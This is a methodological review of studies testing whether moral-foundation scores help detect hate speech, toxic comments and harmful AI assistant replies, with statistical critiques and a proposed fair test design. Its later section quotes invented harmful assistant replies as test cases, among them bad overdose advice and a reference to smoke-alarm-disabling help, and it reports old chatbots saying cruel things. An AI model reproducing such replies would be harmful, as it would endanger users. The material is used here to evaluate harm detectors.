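Hateful writing is full of moral language, so moral scores should help a detector find it, though they may add little if the detector already uses swear words, slurs and a toxicity score. Researchers have reported gains from adding moral information in several experiments, but most of the gains are small, and something besides moral content also changed in every experiment.

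### Why moral scores might help

*The (moral) language of hate* (Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that hate and moral language go together. It examined three kinds of hateful text, starting with English translations of Nazi speeches, articles and *Mein Kampf*, in which the researchers scored every sentence with DDR. Sentences that mentioned Jews scored higher on purity and lower on care than other sentences. Sentences that mentioned Germans scored higher on fairness, loyalty and authority. The differences were modest, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations.

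They then measured how close slurs in 25 languages lie to moral words. The paper is inconsistent about which moral foundation was closest overall. It was purity according to one passage, but loyalty according to the discussion and the breakdown by targeted group. The result also varied by language, with slurs closest to authority in Japanese and Swedish, for example, and to fairness in Finnish.

The third study, which bears most directly on detection, used posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Annotators labelled 27,655 posts for the five moral vices and for two kinds of hate, attacks on a group's human dignity and calls for violence. The researchers trained BERT models on these labels, ran them on 4.2 million further posts, and fitted a regression to see which vices went with which kind of hate. Degradation, the vice pole of purity, multiplied the odds of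 an attack on human dignity by 14, and harm multiplied the odds of a call for violence by 53. The human-labelled posts gave similar figures, 15 and 70 respectively.

Both kinds of hate are rare, so even odds ratios this large do not make an excellent detector. In the regression, a typical user's post with no moral vice has log-odds of −3.359 of attacking human dignity, which is a probability of 3.4%. Adding degradation raises the log-odds to −3.359 + 2.649 = −0.71, a probability of 33%, so a detector that flagged every such post would be wrong two times out of three. For calls for violence, harm language raises the probability from 0.09% to 4.5%.

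The labels also overlap by definition, which accounts for some of the association. Calling a group vermin or filth, for example, both attacks its dignity and counts as degradation in the moral sense. The regression included no slurs or swear words as features, so it can't show whether moral labels would improve a detector that already uses those words.

Trager and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tweets they studied. In all four languages, harm and degradation were the moral foundation poles that most often accompanied hate speech. In Italian and Portuguese, every vice, or negative pole, appeared more often in hateful tweets than in other tweets.

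People sometimes cite *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2022) as evidence for moral features, but it tests whether moral words in a post predict hate speech in the replies, not in the post itself. Solovev and Pröllochs collected 691,234 tweets by American politicians, journalists and activists, along with about 35.5 million replies. They counted moral words in the original tweets and used a classifier to find hate speech in the replies. Each extra moral word raised the odds that a reply was hateful by 11% for politicians, 15% for journalists and 16% for activists. Emotional words that weren't moral made almost no difference.

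On average, 3.3% of the replies to politicians' tweets were hateful, and one more moral word in a tweet would correspond to about 3.6%. That could help a platform decide which conversations to watch, but it isn't a reason to flag the tweet itself, since other people wrote the hateful replies.

### Moral scores in open source software

Ehsani and colleagues claim that moral values work better than linguistic cues. They tested their detector on two sets of programmers' comments. One has 404 comments, 101 of them toxic, from GitHub issues, the threads where people report bugs. The other has 15,028 comments, 3,757 of them toxic, from code reviews, in which programmers check each other's changes.

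The researchers added features in three steps:

- The baseline had two features, a politeness score and the Perspective score. An earlier GitHub detector had worked best with this pair.
- The psycholinguistic step added six. Five came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that scores text by the words it contains, and covered swearing, analytic style, confidence, authenticity and emotional tone. The sixth was a sentiment score, also from a word list.
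- The moral step added ten DDR scores, one for each pole, with the Rezapour lexicon supplying the seed words.

The researchers trained three classifiers at each step: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and gradient boosting. An SVM finds the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The researchers tested the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They split the comments into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

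The F1 scores for the toxic class, in percent, were:

| Comments | Classifier | Baseline | + psycholinguistic | + moral | Psycholinguistic gain | Moral gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | SVM | 58.87 | 60.03 | 64.74 | 1.16 | 4.71 |
| Issues | Gradient boosting | 59.83 | 62.75 | 64.83 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| Issues | Logistic regression | 56.08 | 57.86 | 60.13 | 1.78 | 2.27 |
| Code reviews | SVM | 54.60 | 55.42 | 59.46 | 0.82 | 4.04 |
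| Code reviews | Gradient boosting | 45.48 | 60.09 | 67.50 | 14.61 | 7.41 |
| Code reviews | Logistic regression | 54.71 | 56.85 | 61.43 | 2.14 | 4.58 |

Adding moral scores raised F1 in all six rows, and in four of them by more than the psycholinguistic features had. The two exceptions both use gradient boosting, which is awkward because the paper's main results, 64.83% and 67.50%, also come from gradient boosting.

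The results were less favourable on MCC. The moral step was the larger in only two of the six rows, and it slightly lowered MCC for logistic regression on issue comments, from 53.89 to 52.55.

F1 and MCC give different results for the issue comments because the moral scores mostly made the classifiers more likely to flag comments. The recall figures imply that gradient boosting caught about six more of the 101 toxic comments and raised about seven more false alarms. Lowering the old classifier's threshold would have a similar effect without new features. An AUC calculated before applying the threshold would show whether the ranking of comments had improved. However, the paper's ROC figures equal the average of the two classes' recall, so the researchers evidently calculated them after applying the threshold.

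The code reviews provide firmer evidence. Precision and recall both rose for all three classifiers. Gradient boosting caught only about 20 more toxic comments, but its false alarms fell from roughly 2,290 to 1,320. Part of its improvement may reflect a weak baseline, since it scored nine points below the simpler classifiers with the two baseline features. The researchers let it build 1,000 trees of up to ten levels each, and a model that flexible probably learned a lot of noise from only two features.

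The order in which the features were added also affects the comparison with linguistic cues, because the moral scores were never tested on their own. When two sets of features overlap, the gain from what they share is attributed to the set added first. If a swear-word count and a degradation score would both catch the same insult, only the swear-word count, which was added first, shows a gain. This order worked against the moral scores, but there were ten of them and only six psycholinguistic features, so a direct comparison could favor either set.

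### Moral content or word vectors?

The step that added moral features also introduced a new scoring method. LIWC and the sentiment score are based only on words in their lists, whereas DDR uses word vectors to account for similar words too. Any gain could therefore come from the moral content of the lists or simply from using word vectors.

The paper's examples suggest that the improvement came from word vectors. Gradient boosting missed "this is pretty ugly. create it in one assignment" without the moral scores but flagged it with them. Ehsani and colleagues explain that LIWC doesn't count "ugly", "stupid" or "damn" as swear words, while DDR picks them up through their similarity to words on the moral lists. But calling code ugly is a complaint about style. A longer list of insults, or DDR seeded with swear words, might also have caught the comment.

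The moral scores also removed false alarms on comments with no moral content, such as a warning not to call `response.body().string()` twice. All ten scores, including those for care, fairness and loyalty, were higher on average in toxic comments. Toxic comments are unlikely to express more care, so a more plausible explanation is that they contain more ordinary English about people and fewer function names, and ordinary English is closer to every moral list. If so, the scores helped partly by separating conversation from code, which is useful on GitHub but has little to do with morality.

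Degradation stood out, averaging 0.41 in toxic issue comments and 0.35 in the others. The LIWC swearing score differed much more, averaging 2.72 in toxic comments and 0.01 in the others.

The full gradient boosting model still made 75 errors when the researchers tested it on 258 separate comments. It wrongly flagged 30 as toxic, including the question about "killing off" circuit boards and a programmer's apology for a mistake ("Oops, that was dumb"). It missed 45 of the 125 toxic comments, often because the insult contained no rude words, as in one that asked whether somebody had got a stamp "in Kindergarten". Adding the moral scores had corrected 55 errors on these comments, but the researchers don't report how many new errors the scores introduced.

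An earlier experiment did include a control for word vectors. Nokhiz, in *Understanding User Behavior in Social Networks Using Quantified Moral Foundations*, a master's thesis at the University of Kansas, sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. The baseline used the frequencies of words and short phrases, parts of speech, and counts of things like hashtags. Nokhiz then represented each tweet as a vector of 400 numbers, and took five moral scores from the similarity between that vector and the vice words for each foundation. This made it possible to add the vectors, the moral scores, or both. For hateful tweets, the results with logistic regression were:

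| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 27% | 38% |
| Baseline + vectors | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| Baseline + moral scores | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| Baseline + vectors + moral scores | 69% | 29% | 40% |

The vectors alone account for half of the four-point gain. The other half, from 28% to 30% recall, amounts to about three tweets, because the collection had 1,430 hateful tweets and the test set was a random tenth of the data.

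The comparison also isn't quite even, as Nokhiz recognised, because a classifier can fit noise more easily with 400 extra features than with five. A better control would use one score for each of five non-moral topics.

Other results also suggest that the moral scores were measuring something more general. In hateful tweets, the scores for different foundations correlated with each other at between 0.75 and 0.86, so five of them carry little more information than one. Authority and loyalty were the most useful to the classifier, and harm was the least useful. On Gab, by contrast, harm had a strong association with attacks on human dignity and subversion had almost none. The posts and labels differ between the two datasets, so both results could be right, but it is hard to see why harm would matter least for hate speech if the scores measured the foundations they are named after.

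### Profiling people who spread hate

Some early work used moral features to classify people instead of posts. In 2021, the organisers of a shared task called PAN gave research teams 200 tweets from each of several hundred users and asked them to identify the users who spread hate speech. *Analysing Moral Beliefs for Detecting Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter* (Lai, Stranisci and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry named HaMor, for "hate and morality". It combined hate speech classifiers and lists of slurs with mentions of people from vulnerable groups and moral features for loyalty and authority. The team chose those two foundations because they expected moral judgements centred on one's own group to accompany hostility towards minorities. HaMor came 19th out of 67 teams, with an accuracy of 62% in English and 84% in Spanish.

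After the organisers released the test labels, the team tried to improve the system. Word counts for all five foundations gave 67% accuracy in English and 85% in Spanish, compared with 63% and 78% for loyalty and authority alone. Each language had 100 test users, so the differences amount to four users in English and seven in Spanish. The team also had access to the test labels while choosing features, which tends to inflate results. They never ran the improved system without moral features, so the experiment only compares using two foundations with using all five.

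Another weakness is that the moral word counts, which came from the eMFD (in translation for Spanish), increase with text length. In Spanish, nine of the ten poles correlated with being a spreader at 0.13 or more, including purity at 0.41 and fairness at 0.34, perhaps only because the spreaders wrote longer tweets.

### Moral labels as a training signal

A more recent approach uses moral judgements to train the detector, which then needs no moral scores when it runs. Vargas and colleagues call their version Supervised Moral Rationale Attention (SMRA). They developed it on HateBRMoralXplain, a collection of 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments from politicians' Instagram accounts, half of them offensive. They call all the offensive comments hate speech, though some are as mild as saying that a politician is shooting herself in the foot.

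Two annotators gave each comment up to three moral labels and marked their rationales, the words that justified each label. Their agreement was high on the first label (weighted kappa 0.81) and lower on the second (0.67) and third (0.61).

SMRA fine-tunes a BERT model in the usual way with one addition. As a BERT model classifies a text, it gives each token a weight, called attention, that governs how much the token contributes to the result. SMRA penalises the model when its attention differs from the annotators' rationale:

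$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong label, $L$ is the number of tokens, $a_i$ is the attention on token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the annotator marked the token and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ weights the second penalty.

In the invented comment "These people are filth", the rationale is "filth". If the model's attention on the four words is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the attention penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.64)/4 = 0.225. If training shifts the attention to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the penalty falls to 0.03. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so errors in predicting the label still dominated training.

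They compared BERTimbau, a BERT model for Brazilian Portuguese, with and without SMRA:

| Measure | Without SMRA | With SMRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9029 | 0.9114 |
| Macro F1 | 0.9028 | 0.9110 |
| AUC | 0.9651 | 0.9648 |
| Comments where the model's words and the annotator's mostly overlap | 76% | 84% |
| Drop in confidence after deleting the model's words | 0.173 | 0.153 |

The paper's table shows an accuracy gain of 0.0085, which is six comments in the 700-comment test set, but its text gives the gain as 0.0004. Neither accuracy gain would be distinguishable from chance on a test of this size, and AUC didn't improve.

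The explanations improved more clearly. After SMRA training, the words the model relied on matched the annotators' choices better, which is what the attention penalty rewards. But deleting those words lowered the model's confidence a little less than before, so the explanations became more like a person's without better showing what drove the prediction. The researchers also measured how well the model separated offensive from inoffensive comments that mention groups such as women, gay people or evangelicals. All three measures fell slightly, with the largest drop from 0.937 to 0.920.

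SMRA did not help every model. The multilingual model mBERT scored 53% without it and 54% with it, barely above guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 82%, so something probably went wrong in mBERT's training, and its results are weak evidence about whether moral rationales help.

The obvious alternative to a moral rationale is an ordinary one, in which annotators mark the words that make a comment hateful. An earlier method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains on ordinary rationales. Vargas and colleagues report that SMRA's explanations match human rationales better than SRA's do, but they apparently compared each method's explanations with its own kind of rationale. They don't report SRA's accuracy, so the paper doesn't show whether training on moral rationales produces a better detector than training on ordinary ones.

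The same researchers tried adding morality to prompts. They asked GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to detect hate speech, either as the only task or together with naming the moral values in the comment and explaining the choice. Some prompts also included a definition of hate speech or a description of how the comments were collected. The F1 scores on the Portuguese comments were:

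| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, hate only | GPT-4o-mini, hate and morality | Llama, hate only | Llama, hate and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| With definition | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| With data description | 0.822 | 0.893 | 0.818 | 0.807 |

In the first two rows, the moral task changed F1 by less than 0.01 in either direction. The one large gain, 0.071, came with GPT-4o-mini, where describing the data had lowered F1 and adding the moral task reversed the drop. Llama did slightly worse with the same prompt. Adding a definition of hate speech to the plain prompt helped more reliably, raising F1 by 0.029 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.079 for Llama.

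The paper describes several sarcastic comments that Llama labelled correctly only when the prompt with the definition also asked about morality. Llama's overall F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.893 with that addition, so it must have lost at least as much on other comments as it gained on these.

### CHARM as a hate speech detector

The largest gain attributed to moral supervision comes from CHARM, the moral scorer that estimates hate speech as part of its work. On held-out tweets from MFTCXplain, Fu and Rizoiu compared its hate speech estimates with those of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, fine-tuned without moral labels:

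| Model | F1 for hate speech | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini with four examples | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

About 39% of the tweets in the collection are hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.56. The margin between CHARM and the fine-tuned model looks more impressive against that baseline. The difference in AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

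The moral labels may not explain the whole difference, however. CHARM was also trained on about 34,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences from other collections, roughly ten times as many texts as MFTCXplain contains. Extra training on social media text might have helped, whatever its labels. CHARM also used rationales and cooperation scores, and Fu and Rizoiu didn't report how well it detected hate speech without them. A clean test would keep the texts, the rationales and the architecture, and remove only the moral labels.

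### Designing a fair test

A study could settle whether moral features improve detection by training the same classifier on four sets of features: a baseline, the baseline with lexical cues, the baseline with moral scores, and the baseline with both. The baseline should be the best toxicity detector available, because any new feature could easily improve a weak one. The lexical cues should include slurs, insults and word frequencies as well as swear words.

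A fifth set is needed to deal with word vectors. It has the baseline, the lexical cues and DDR scores for non-moral topics such as cooking, weather and furniture. There should be as many of these lists as there are moral ones, with words of similar length and frequency, and the same vectors should serve for both. Three comparisons then answer three separate questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
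| Baseline + moral scores, against baseline + lexical cues | Do moral scores work better than lexical cues? |
| Baseline + both, against baseline + lexical cues | Do moral scores add anything to lexical cues? |
| Baseline + both, against baseline + lexical cues + non-moral scores | Does the gain come from moral content? |

One control list per topic isn't enough, since it might be helpful or useless by luck. Drawing a hundred sets of non-moral lists would show how much gain to expect from word vectors in general. Some of the sets should be about unpleasant things that aren't immoral, such as illness, storms and broken machines, because vice words are nearly all negative and a score that measured only negativity could otherwise be mistaken for a moral one.

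Earlier studies have used such controls. Kennedy and colleagues compared the slurs in their study with 48 LIWC categories as well as with moral words. The slurs were closer to loyalty than to all but five of the categories, including anger, home and references to women. Solovev and Pröllochs checked their result by replacing moral words with the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and found effects close to zero. On tweets their model hadn't seen, adding moral word counts to the other features multiplied the share of variation it explained by 1.22 to 1.55, depending on the group of users.

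Moral scores taken from a language model's activations also call for caution. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined internal features that respond to moral sentences but not to neutral ones, and found that many were responding to the phrase "is morally". These features became active when that phrase appeared with neutral content, and were almost inactive when moral content appeared with "is typically" instead. Anyone who uses such scores would need to run the same check.

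The results also need confidence intervals, which the open source and SMRA papers lack. Because both classifiers label the same texts, only the texts they disagree on affect the comparison. If the two BERTimbau models disagreed on 40 of the 700 comments, with the SMRA version right on 23 and the ordinary version right on 17, SMRA's lead would be the six comments reported. The standard error of that difference would be about $\sqrt{23+17}=6.3$, so the 95% interval would run from −6 to 18 comments, or from −0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. At the same rate of disagreement, narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 2,200 test comments.

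F1 and MCC have no formula this simple, but one can resample the test texts many times, recalculate both classifiers' scores each time, and see how much the difference varies. Comments from the same author or thread should stay together, both in the resampling and when splitting the data into training and test sets. Fine-tuned models also vary between training runs, so each model needs several runs.

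Finally, the test data should contain harmful texts as often as they occur in practice. If gradient boosting had the same recall and false alarm rate on all 1,496 non-toxic issue comments, not just the 303 that Ehsani and colleagues kept, its F1 would be about 0.41 without the moral scores and 0.40 with them. The extra false alarms from adding the moral scores lower F1 only slightly in the reduced set, but in the full set they would cancel the gain.

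## Applying moral features to AI assistant outputs

The experiments described so far used text that people wrote. Replies from AI assistants are harder to classify because a safe refusal of a dangerous request can be full of moral vocabulary, often explaining that the request is illegal or could hurt somebody, while calm instructions for carrying it out may contain none. No published study appears to have added moral-foundation scores to a harm detector and tested it on assistant replies labelled for harm. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, such as identifying the moral rule that a chatbot's remark breaks.

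### How replies differ from posts

AI assistants' replies are longer than social media posts. In the collections that Chen and colleagues assembled to test MoVa, tweets averaged 19 tokens, Reddit comments 42, and language models' answers to adversarial questions 109. An average answer almost reaches CHARM's limit of 128 tokens. If an assistant gave a long legal warning and then complied with the request, CHARM might score only the warning.

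Length also dilutes word-frequency scores. One degrading word makes up 10% of a ten-word post but only 0.3% of a 300-word reply. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely in long replies. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless replies that are 20 sentences long.

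Harm is also a broader category in assistant replies than in social media posts. WildGuard is a guard model, a classifier that checks an assistant's inputs and outputs. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reproduces a policy based on WildGuard's labelling guidelines. Under this policy, a reply is harmful if it contains hateful or sexually explicit language, helps with fraud or other illegal activity, or spreads false information, and the judge should use common sense about anything else. Of these categories, only hateful or sexually explicit language resembles what toxicity classifiers learn from social media.

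Hostility towards a group can be expressed politely. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast "shoot those immigrants" with "let's donate a boat for them to go home". Both attack the same people, but only the first contains an obviously violent word. The researchers used Perspective API to measure explicit toxicity in revised replies and a GPT model to judge the subtler biases, but they did not measure how often Perspective misses harmful chatbot text.

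Whether a reply is harmful depends on its prompt. "Yes, go ahead" may be harmless or disastrous. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard separately classifies whether the user's request is malicious, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. Moral scorers built for posts take a single text, with no separate input for the prompt. Pasting the prompt in front of the reply is a crude solution, because a prompt about killing somebody would then raise the harm score however the assistant answered.

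### Four replies and three scorers

The four invented replies below show how these differences affect a detector.

| Reply | What the user asked | What the assistant wrote | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | For an opinion on a poem | "This poem is filth, and so are you." | Yes |
| Refusal | How to disable a neighbour's smoke alarm | "I can't help with that. It is illegal, and it could harm or even kill someone." | No |
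| Neutral assistance | How to disable a neighbour's smoke alarm | Polite, numbered instructions that would work and contain no moral words | Yes |
| Bad advice | What to do about a friend who has swallowed a whole packet of sleeping pills | "Let her sleep it off and check on her in the morning." | Yes |

The word-list scores come from counting, assuming the list includes "filth", "illegal", "harm" and "kill" as vice words and no other word in these replies. The other two columns show what those scorers would probably do, based on how they work.

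| Reply | Word list: share of vice words | Trained scorer | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1/8 = 0.13 | High purity | Purity, and probably care |
| Refusal | 3/16 = 0.19 | High care and authority | Care and authority |
| Neutral assistance | 0 | Low on every foundation | Care, if the model works out what the instructions are for |
| Bad advice | 0 | Some care | Care |

The word list gives the only harmless reply the highest score. No threshold can fix that, and the AUC for these four replies is 0, worse than guessing. Training on assistant replies might give moral words a negative weight, making them count as a sign of safety. That would rank the refusal correctly but make the insult look safer than it is. The resulting classifier would mainly detect refusals, which guard models such as WildGuard already recognise.

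A trained scorer uses context, but it still estimates which moral concerns a text involves. Even CHARM, which separates the poles, was trained on labels that count a text condemning harm as "harm", so the refusal could score high on that pole. CHARM's built-in hate speech estimate might help detect the insult, but there is no reason to expect it to flag the advice about sleeping pills.

A prompted language model has enough general knowledge to recognize that letting the friend sleep could kill her, if it is also given the question. The MoVa prompt would not use that knowledge, because its yes-or-no format would give both the refusal and the bad advice a 1 for care.

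A more useful score would record whether the reply upholds or violates each foundation, given the question. For a question $q$, a reply $r$ and a foundation $f$:

$$m_f(q,r)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the reply upholds the foundation}\\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if it is unrelated}\\ -1 & \text{if it violates the foundation}\end{cases}$$

The refusal would then get +1 for care and the bad advice −1. But a model that can assign these signs correctly has already largely judged whether the reply is harmful. The moral scores might be just a harm judgement split into five parts, so they would have to detect harm better than the same model does when asked directly whether the reply is harmful.

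### The Moral Integrity Corpus

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) links moral foundations directly to chatbot replies. It contains 38,000 pairs of prompts and replies and 99,000 "rules of thumb" about them. A rule of thumb is a short general judgement about conduct, such as "Breaking the law is wrong."

Three annotators read each pair, and each wrote one rule that applied to it. They then recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, how many people worldwide would accept the rule, how serious it would be to break it, and which foundations it involved, from a list that included liberty.

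One reply can violate some rules and fit others. In one example, a chatbot asked about marijuana answered that it smoked to relax and ease anxiety. The reply violates the rules against using harmful substances and breaking the law. It fits a rule that allows recreational drugs and another that lets people choose any medical treatment that works. The corpus includes all of these judgements, and none is marked as the correct one.

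Ziems and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the foundations. The better one was ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 75.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 40.8 |
| People | 57.3 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 30.8 |

ALBERT saw only the rule, without the prompt or the reply, so these figures don't measure how well it would score replies. They also don't show that ALBERT understands morality better than people do. The reference labels apparently came from the person who wrote each rule, and new annotators then labelled the rules out of context, so the low human scores show how often two people sort the same rule differently. A model trained on tens of thousands of such labels can learn the annotators' typical habits, which no single annotator follows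 exactly.

Predicting whether a reply agreed with a rule did require reading the conversation. People were better at this than the models, with an F1 of 82.9 compared with the models' 76.0.

The labels also follow different conventions from those in MFTCXplain, the tweets that CHARM learned from. To qualify, annotators had to answer at least six of seven test questions correctly. The correct answer for "Lying is wrong" was betrayal, and for sharing medical information without permission it was subversion. In MFTCXplain, dishonesty belongs under cheating. A dishonest answer from an assistant would therefore violate loyalty under the first scheme and fairness under MFTCXplain's, so a weight learned from one collection would not carry over to the other.

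#### What the selection of texts leaves out

The corpus cannot show what a moral word list misses, because the researchers used a word list to choose the texts. They started with nearly 5 million questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and kept the 217,700 where the question and its most popular human answer each contained both a word from the Rezapour lexicon and a strongly subjective word.

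They put each question to three chatbots of the time, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, which produced 653,100 replies. They kept only replies that contained a word from the lexicon, then used classifiers to select those that were understandable, specific, relevant and morally loaded. This left 93,542 replies, and annotators labelled a random subset. The classifiers were weak, with F1 scores of about 0.56 to 0.63 for moral content.

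Every reply in the corpus contains a word from the Rezapour lexicon. The instructions for disabling a smoke alarm would therefore have been filtered out, and a detector that flagged every reply with a lexicon word would achieve 100% recall on the corpus. The corpus also can't show how common moral content is in ordinary chatbot conversations.

The annotators were 186 crowdworkers in the United States, 25% of whom leaned conservative. The chatbots behaved very differently from current assistants. One chatbot, when asked whether all life is of equal value, said it would enjoy seeing the user's dog die in a fight with its own dog.

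The corpus is more useful for showing how a prompt can change what a reply means. When one user asked a chatbot about its latest romantic interest, it replied, "I discovered how much I love my sister." On its own, the sentence is affectionate and might score high on care or loyalty. With other questions, such as which family member the chatbot would choose to kill, almost any direct answer breaks a moral rule, even a single name.

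#### Later scorers and the corpus

Both Chen and colleagues and Fu and Rizoiu used the corpus to test moral scorers on unfamiliar text. Averaged over the five foundations without liberty, the results were:

| Scorer | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MoVa | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| CHARM | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Mformer | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| MoralBERT | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The scores in this table are based on the rules that people wrote, not on the chatbot's replies. Chen and colleagues report that the rules average under eight words. A rule about the chatbot's love for its sister would probably mention incest, whereas the reply contains nothing so explicit, so scores on the replies would probably be lower.

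Fu and Rizoiu suggest that CHARM performs worse than MoVa here because the rules are abstract, while CHARM was trained mainly on opinionated posts and news. Assistant replies are often neither abstract rules nor opinions, so the ranking might change again.

One way to connect the two would be to have a model write a rule for each reply and then score the rule. Ziems and colleagues trained models to write such rules. People rated the rules from their best model, a version of the language model T5, 4.02 out of 5 for relevance on average, compared with 4.03 for human-written rules. But nearly 28% of the model's rules were irrelevant, so a moral scorer would often judge the wrong issue. A current language model would probably write better rules, and it could also take the question into account.

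Chen, Chen and colleagues took a related approach. They trained small language models on prompt and reply pairs from the corpus, with explanations that went from the actions in a reply to their consequences, then to the foundations involved, and finally to a judgement. This approach uses the foundations to assess whole exchanges, but the main tests measured how well the models rewrote bad replies, so they don't show whether moral scores would improve a harm detector.

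### Scoring real replies on Schwartz's values

The closest test on harm-labelled replies uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values instead of moral foundations. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) scored 5,000 replies on Schwartz's ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They took two replies to each of 2,500 questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of language models' answers to risky questions, with labels for safety and type of harm.

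The researchers used a score of +1 for a reply that aligns with a value, −1 for one that opposes it, and 0 for one with no connection to it. GPT-4 labelled every reply five times with different prompts, and the researchers took a majority vote. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology reviewed the replies on which GPT-4's answers varied too much.

One question in the collection is how much hitmen cost. The first reply, a warning that hiring one is illegal, scored +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The second, which calmly gave a price range, scored −1 for conformity and security, and +1 for achievement because it completed the task. Signed scores can therefore separate a refusal full of legal language from a harmful answer in neutral language, which the word list in the smoke alarm example could not do.

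The researchers mapped 500 replies in two dimensions by their value scores and reported a clear boundary between safe and unsafe ones. Safe replies mostly aligned with security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe replies usually conflicted with these values. Some types of harm were also associated with particular values, such as illegal activity with security.

This is encouraging but is not a detection result, because the researchers did not train a harm classifier on the value scores. There is therefore no precision or recall to compare with a guard model's. The mapping method, t-SNE, keeps similar points together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The result is also partly circular because GPT-4 saw both the question and the reply. If it recognised that a reply helped with a crime, it would naturally mark the reply as opposing security and conformity, so the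 boundary may largely reflect GPT-4's ability to recognise harm.

Human checks only partly support the labels. On 200 replies labelled from scratch, GPT-4 was about as consistent across prompts as the three people were with each other, at around 0.72 for the ten values. The people agreed much more when they revised GPT-4's labels, but seeing the same suggested answers would push them towards agreement anyway.

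Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict the value scores. The best, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 83.2% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied by value:

| Value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tradition | 96.3% |
| Stimulation | 94.4% |
| Hedonism | 93.5% |
| Universalism | 89.8% |
| Conformity | 76.7% |
| Security | 71.6% |
| Benevolence | 63.0% |

Accuracy was highest for values that rarely came up, such as stimulation and hedonism, where a model can do well by answering 0 almost every time. Security and benevolence, which are among the values that separate safe replies from unsafe ones, had the lowest accuracy of the ten values. A harm detector would therefore depend on some of the least reliable predictions.

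*Value FULCRA* provides indirect evidence about Moral Foundations Theory because it uses Schwartz's values instead. Benevolence overlaps with care, and conformity with authority, but Schwartz's list has no close counterpart to purity. Moral Foundations Theory also lacks a close counterpart to achievement, which captures how a harmful reply can still help the person who asked. The study supports using signed scores that take the question into account, but it doesn't establish whether care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity are the right dimensions.

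Later work has tried to make such scoring more reliable. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) reports that large prompted models are biased towards common values, while small fine-tuned models perform poorly when a value appears in an unfamiliar form. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) combines both kinds of model. A large model reduces a reply to a general idea, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a small fine-tuned model then identifies the value that idea expresses.

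Chen and colleagues compared MoVa with a version of CLAVE and a fine-tuned Mistral model on language models' answers labelled for Schwartz's values. The fine-tuned systems did best on questions like those in their training data. On new questions, MoVa was the most accurate, at 0.87. This favours prompting over fine-tuning for a detector that will be used on unfamiliar requests, although the labels covered values, not harm.

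*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) applies the same kind of scoring to newer assistants. It collected 14,800 responses from ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o rated how closely each response followed a value, from 1 to 6, and how strongly it endorsed or rejected the value, from −2 to +2. The study maps the values the models express and was not designed to detect harmful replies.

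### Checking a text against a stated principle

A detector could also check whether a text breaks a specific rule. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DENEVIL*, did this for short stories that language models had completed. They used 522 moral principles, each assigned to one of the five foundations. A classifier took one principle and one text as input and predicted whether the text complied with or violated the principle.

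The researchers trained the classifier on about 14,500 texts by people and language models. The version they used for most of their evaluations had an F1 of 90.2% on similar texts. On 1,000 pairs of compliant and violating texts from GPT-4, which had supplied none of the training data, F1 fell to 79.2%. AUC fell less, from 0.98 to 0.92, so part of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold. Anyone who monitors an assistant through several model updates should expect a similar loss of accuracy.

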